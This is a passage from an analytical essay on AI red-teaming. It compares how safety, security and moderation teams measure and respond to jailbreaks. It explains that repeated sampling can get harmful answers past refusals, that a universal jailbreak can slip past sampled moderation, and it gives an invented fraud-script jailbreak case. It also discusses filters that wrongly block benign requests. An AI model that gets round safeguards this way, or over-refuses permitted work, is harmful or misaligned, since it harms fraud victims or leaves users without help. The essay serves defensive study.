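The case for merging the teams is persuasive when a thief wants customer records, because the thief might reach them through either a chatbot or the database behind it. The case is weaker for content misuse. Someone who wants a fraud script is after the model's output, and breaking into the developer's servers would be a very hard way to get it. Sinha and colleagues also note that cyber red teams traditionally deal with harm to organisations. They would have a merged team consult psychologists, chemists or virologists when the harm is to other people.

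Majumdar and colleagues would also borrow from cybersecurity, but they object that most AI red-teaming starts too late. They think a red team should challenge a plan before anyone carries it out, beginning with whether the product needs AI at all. With Grok's image editor, such a red team might have asked what would happen when Grok's account replied publicly beneath strangers' photos, a question that people hired to jailbreak the finished model would have had little reason to ask.

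A company's statement that it has "red-teamed" a model therefore reveals little unless it specifies who tested what.

### One attempt or the best of many

Testers who agree on what they are doing can still produce numbers that aren't comparable. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which testers got a harmful answer. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) show in *Comparison requires valid measurement* how much this rate depends on the number of attempts. If a request succeeds with probability *p* on each independent try, the chance of at least one success in *K* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*. A request with a 1% chance of success per try therefore has about a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries.

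A safety team that measures the average answer would correctly report 1% for this model, while a security team that lets an attacker keep trying would correctly report 98%.

The paper that introduced one jailbreak method reported that it succeeded on 89% of requests, against 31% for an older method. But the new method was judged on the most promising of 392 answers to each request, and the older method on a single answer.

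Chouldechova and colleagues also tested repetition without a jailbreak. They put 160 supposedly forbidden requests to a version of Llama 2 and sampled 50 answers to each, at a setting that makes the model's wording highly random. The model gave at least one harmful answer to 83% of the requests. In an earlier study using the same requests, the rate was 31% for a single try, and the best jailbreak reached 88% with about 50 tries. The two studies judged answers differently, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but repetition alone seems to have worked almost as well as the best jailbreak. This is a problem for definitions that depend on someone getting around a safeguard, because asking the same question 50 times takes hardly any ingenuity.

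Some of those requests weren't forbidden, either. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues looked at ten requests about political activities and thought only one clearly called for an answer that would break OpenAI's policy. Moderators are probably less likely to make this mistake because they start from a written rule.

Automated judges can also give equally harmful models different scores, even when the judge is equally accurate on both. Suppose two models each give harmful answers half the time, and the judge classifies about 80% of each model's answers correctly. If it catches 76% of the first model's harmful answers and wrongly flags 16% of its harmless ones, the measured rate of harmful answers is 46% (0.5 × 76% + 0.5 × 16%). If it catches 90% of the second model's harmful answers and wrongly flags 30% of its harmless ones, the measured rate is 60%.

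### A filter that stops 99% of forbidden requests

In a hypothetical example, a chatbot receives 10 million requests a day, and 1,000 of them seek forbidden help. A filter stops 99% of those, so 10 succeed. The violation rate is 1 per million requests.

Now suppose that five of the 1,000 requests use a universal jailbreak that always works. All five succeed, along with about 10 of the other 995 (1%). The total is about 15, and the violation rate rises to 1.5 per million.

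Moderators who check random samples would almost certainly miss this. A sample of 100,000 requests would contain on average 0.1 violations before the jailbreak and 0.15 after it, so most samples would contain none on either day. A safety team would find that the filter still stops 98.5% of forbidden requests. But it stops none of the requests that use the jailbreak, which a security team would call a complete failure. If somebody publishes the jailbreak and everyone who wants forbidden help uses it, all 1,000 forbidden requests will succeed the next day.

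The average can even improve while the jailbreak still works. Suppose the developer retrains the filter so that it stops 99.9% of ordinary forbidden requests but still misses the jailbreak. About one ordinary forbidden request then succeeds, plus the five that use the jailbreak, and the violation rate falls to 0.6 per million, which is lower than before the jailbreak appeared.

None of these rates measures harm, which depends on how much each answer raises the user's chance of doing damage and how bad that damage would be. All 15 answers might be fraud scripts no better than those a search engine finds, or one of them might be a workable procedure for growing a pathogen.

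Social networks can count views as a partial substitute for estimating harm. Facebook (2019) explained that it measures prevalence by views because online content does harm "by being seen". View counts are little help with a private answer to one user.

The filter also blocks some benign requests. If it wrongly blocks 1% of the 9,999,000 benign requests it receives each day, it stops about 100,000 of them. On the day the jailbreak appears, it correctly blocks about 985 forbidden requests, so roughly 99 of every 100 blocks are mistakes. A security team that measures only resistance to attack may not care about these mistakes, but a safety team would see a less useful model, and moderators would have many complaints to answer.

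Closing an account after one block would be reckless, and even three blocks are weaker evidence than they might seem, because a filter's mistakes aren't independent. Someone who tests computer networks for a living may trigger the same filter all day. If the mistakes were independent, an innocent user would have only a one-in-a-million chance of being wrongly blocked on three requests out of three.

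In *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), Meta estimates that it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of the hundreds of billions of pieces of content that people produced on Facebook and Instagram in a quarter. The invented filter is at least ten times worse by that measure. But Meta's figure is a share of all content, so it doesn't show what share of removals were mistakes. A rate below 0.1% could still mean many mistakes, since 0.1% of even 100 billion is 100 million.

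### One fraud report, three teams

In another invented case, a researcher finds a prompt that gets a chatbot to write scripts for telephone fraud, in which the caller pretends to work for the victim's bank and persuades the victim to move their savings. The prompt works nine times out of ten, but only for fraud, so it isn't a universal jailbreak. The researcher sends it to three teams at the company.

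**The safety team** treats the scripts as evidence of how the model behaves in general. They write several hundred requests about different kinds of fraud and try each with and without the prompt. The model helps fairly often even without it, so they regard the prompt as a minor part of the problem. They add examples to the next round of refusal training and check that the model will still help a bank write a warning to its customers. This takes months, and the prompt keeps working in the meantime.

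The safety team may also want to know how much the scripts help a criminal, which is hard to find out because fraudsters hide what they do. To test this, the AI Security Institute has developed tasks that imitate the successive steps of a fraud or cybercrime, since a single question and answer shows little about how useful a model would be over a whole operation.

**The security team** first decides whether the report is in scope. Google would treat it as a content issue for someone else to handle. At Microsoft it might qualify for investigation under "malicious uses", but without a severity rating. A team that accepts the report reproduces the attack, finds out why the safeguard failed and blocks the prompt, perhaps within days. It then tells the researcher and looks for variants. If the researcher replies that a plain request often produces the same content, the team may close the case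 because there is no bypass left to block.

Blocking one prompt may also achieve little. Barton-Cooper and Gleave mention that research by one of them found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models by combining simple, public techniques. Sinha and colleagues suggest recording the underlying weakness as a class that may never be fully fixed, and each working attack as a separate vulnerability within it. Security specialists already manage some unfixable flaws, such as Spectre, a weakness in modern processors, by blocking known attacks, making new ones harder to develop and adding other layers of defence.

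**The moderation team** starts with the accounts. It searches the logs for similar requests and finds 40 users, including a novelist, two people who train bank staff and three whose accounts have each produced thousands of scripts in several languages. The moderators close those three accounts, look for linked ones and warn the banks named in the scripts. They leave the novelist alone. The prompt still works for anyone who opens a new account.

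Moderators can do this on a very large scale. In 2025 Meta removed over 159 million scam advertisements, 92% of them before anyone reported them, and 10.9 million accounts linked to scam centres, though these figures don't show how much money people lost. Closing accounts is also a less complete answer here than on a social network, because the company's own chatbot wrote the scripts. Tech Coalition's *Your generative AI product is evolving fast* points out that earlier platforms distributed content, whereas generative AI creates it.

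The teams disagree most if the scripts are no better than those anyone can find online. A security team that grades jailbreaks by capability gain would rank the report last. The safety team would still count a failure, because the model did something the developer had trained it not to do. The moderators would still close the three accounts, because someone can cheat people with mediocre scripts too.

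A national security official might not take the case. If an organised gang used the prompt, the criminal misuse team at Britain's AI Security Institute would probably be interested, but the case would fall outside the priorities of Trump's June 2026 order.

### Combining the repairs

A developer can use all of these repairs together. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes an imaginary developer that trains its model to refuse, filters requests and answers, checks users' identities, bans accounts and reports the worst offenders to the police. It also pays for jailbreaks, and buys them on black markets once an amateur could afford them. Every 24 hours it updates the model and the filters against newly discovered attacks.

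Clymer and colleagues, some of whom work at the AI Security Institute, also propose a way to get from a jailbreak test to an estimate of harm:

1. Experts write a representative set of harmful requests. Red teamers try to get them answered, and the developer records how many each person gets answered and how long it takes.
2. The developer adds the time that account bans would cost an attacker. A separate team measures this, because constant bans would interrupt the search for jailbreaks.
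3. The developer estimates how long a novice would need to cause the harm without the model, with an unprotected model and with the protected one. It also estimates how much time novices are willing to spend.
4. The added risk is the risk with the protected model minus the risk with no model. If this is heading above a limit set in advance, the developer has to strengthen the safeguards or restrict access.

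Under this method, a jailbreak is serious if it makes an attack take no more time than people are prepared to spend on it. This combines the security team's measure (effort) with the safety team's concern (harm). The weak part is the third step, which depends on experts' guesses about how criminals behave. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), published a month earlier, concluded that red-teaming can show how hard it is to reach a dangerous capability, but that relating this difficulty to overall risk needs more research.

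The method also suits some harms better than others. Clymer and colleagues consider large-scale harm by a novice with less than $30,000. Telephone fraud is closer to the opposite, since professionals do modest damage thousands of times. A developer could adapt the calculation, but would need to know how many more victims a gang can reach with the model's help, not just whether a beginner succeeds.

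### Do the labels cause the priorities?

Leal (2025), in *Security methods, safety goals*, argues that the name a company gives the problem affects how it handles it. A company that treats a problem only as security tends to staff and measure it that way, and may overlook biased treatment or manipulation. One that treats everything as safety and forgets about attackers may have impressive documents but a chatbot that fails against even a mediocre jailbreak. Leal is drawing on professional experience running automated attacks on chatbots and hasn't measured the effect.

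A label clearly has consequences when a rule depends on it. If the drafters of the EU code had put jailbreaks under security, some developers would have had no duty to resist them. The Commerce Department could force Fable 5 offline in a day because it already had export-control powers for national security. No comparable power exists for an ordinary product fault. At a company, whether a researcher gets paid depends on the scope of the bug bounty.

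In other cases, the priorities seem to come before the name. Microsoft's AI red team expanded from computer security to psychological harm because GPT-4 could do things that earlier systems couldn't, but the team kept its name. Companies have put their strongest safeguards on a few subjects such as biological misuse, as Davies found, whether they call this work safety or security.

Some vendors neglect jailbreaks without having classified them as somebody else's problem. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (2025) classes 44% of vendors as silent, meaning that their disclosure policies don't mention AI. Many of these vendors build applications on generative AI, and they may not have thought about jailbreaks.

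Britain's renaming of its institute doesn't show whether a name changes priorities, because Kyle removed bias from the remit at the same time. The institute did no visible work on bias afterwards, but he could have given the same instruction to an institute with "safety" in its name. The AI Security Institute still described itself as dedicated to "AI safety and security research" in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*.

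The evidence fits a modest version of Leal's argument. Ministers and companies usually choose a label that suits what they already want to do, but the label can make their policies harder to reverse. An institute that calls itself a security body will tend to recruit people who know about weapons and computer intrusion, and to make agreements with intelligence agencies. A later minister who wanted it to test for discrimination could change its remit quickly, but hiring people who knew how to do the work would take much longer.
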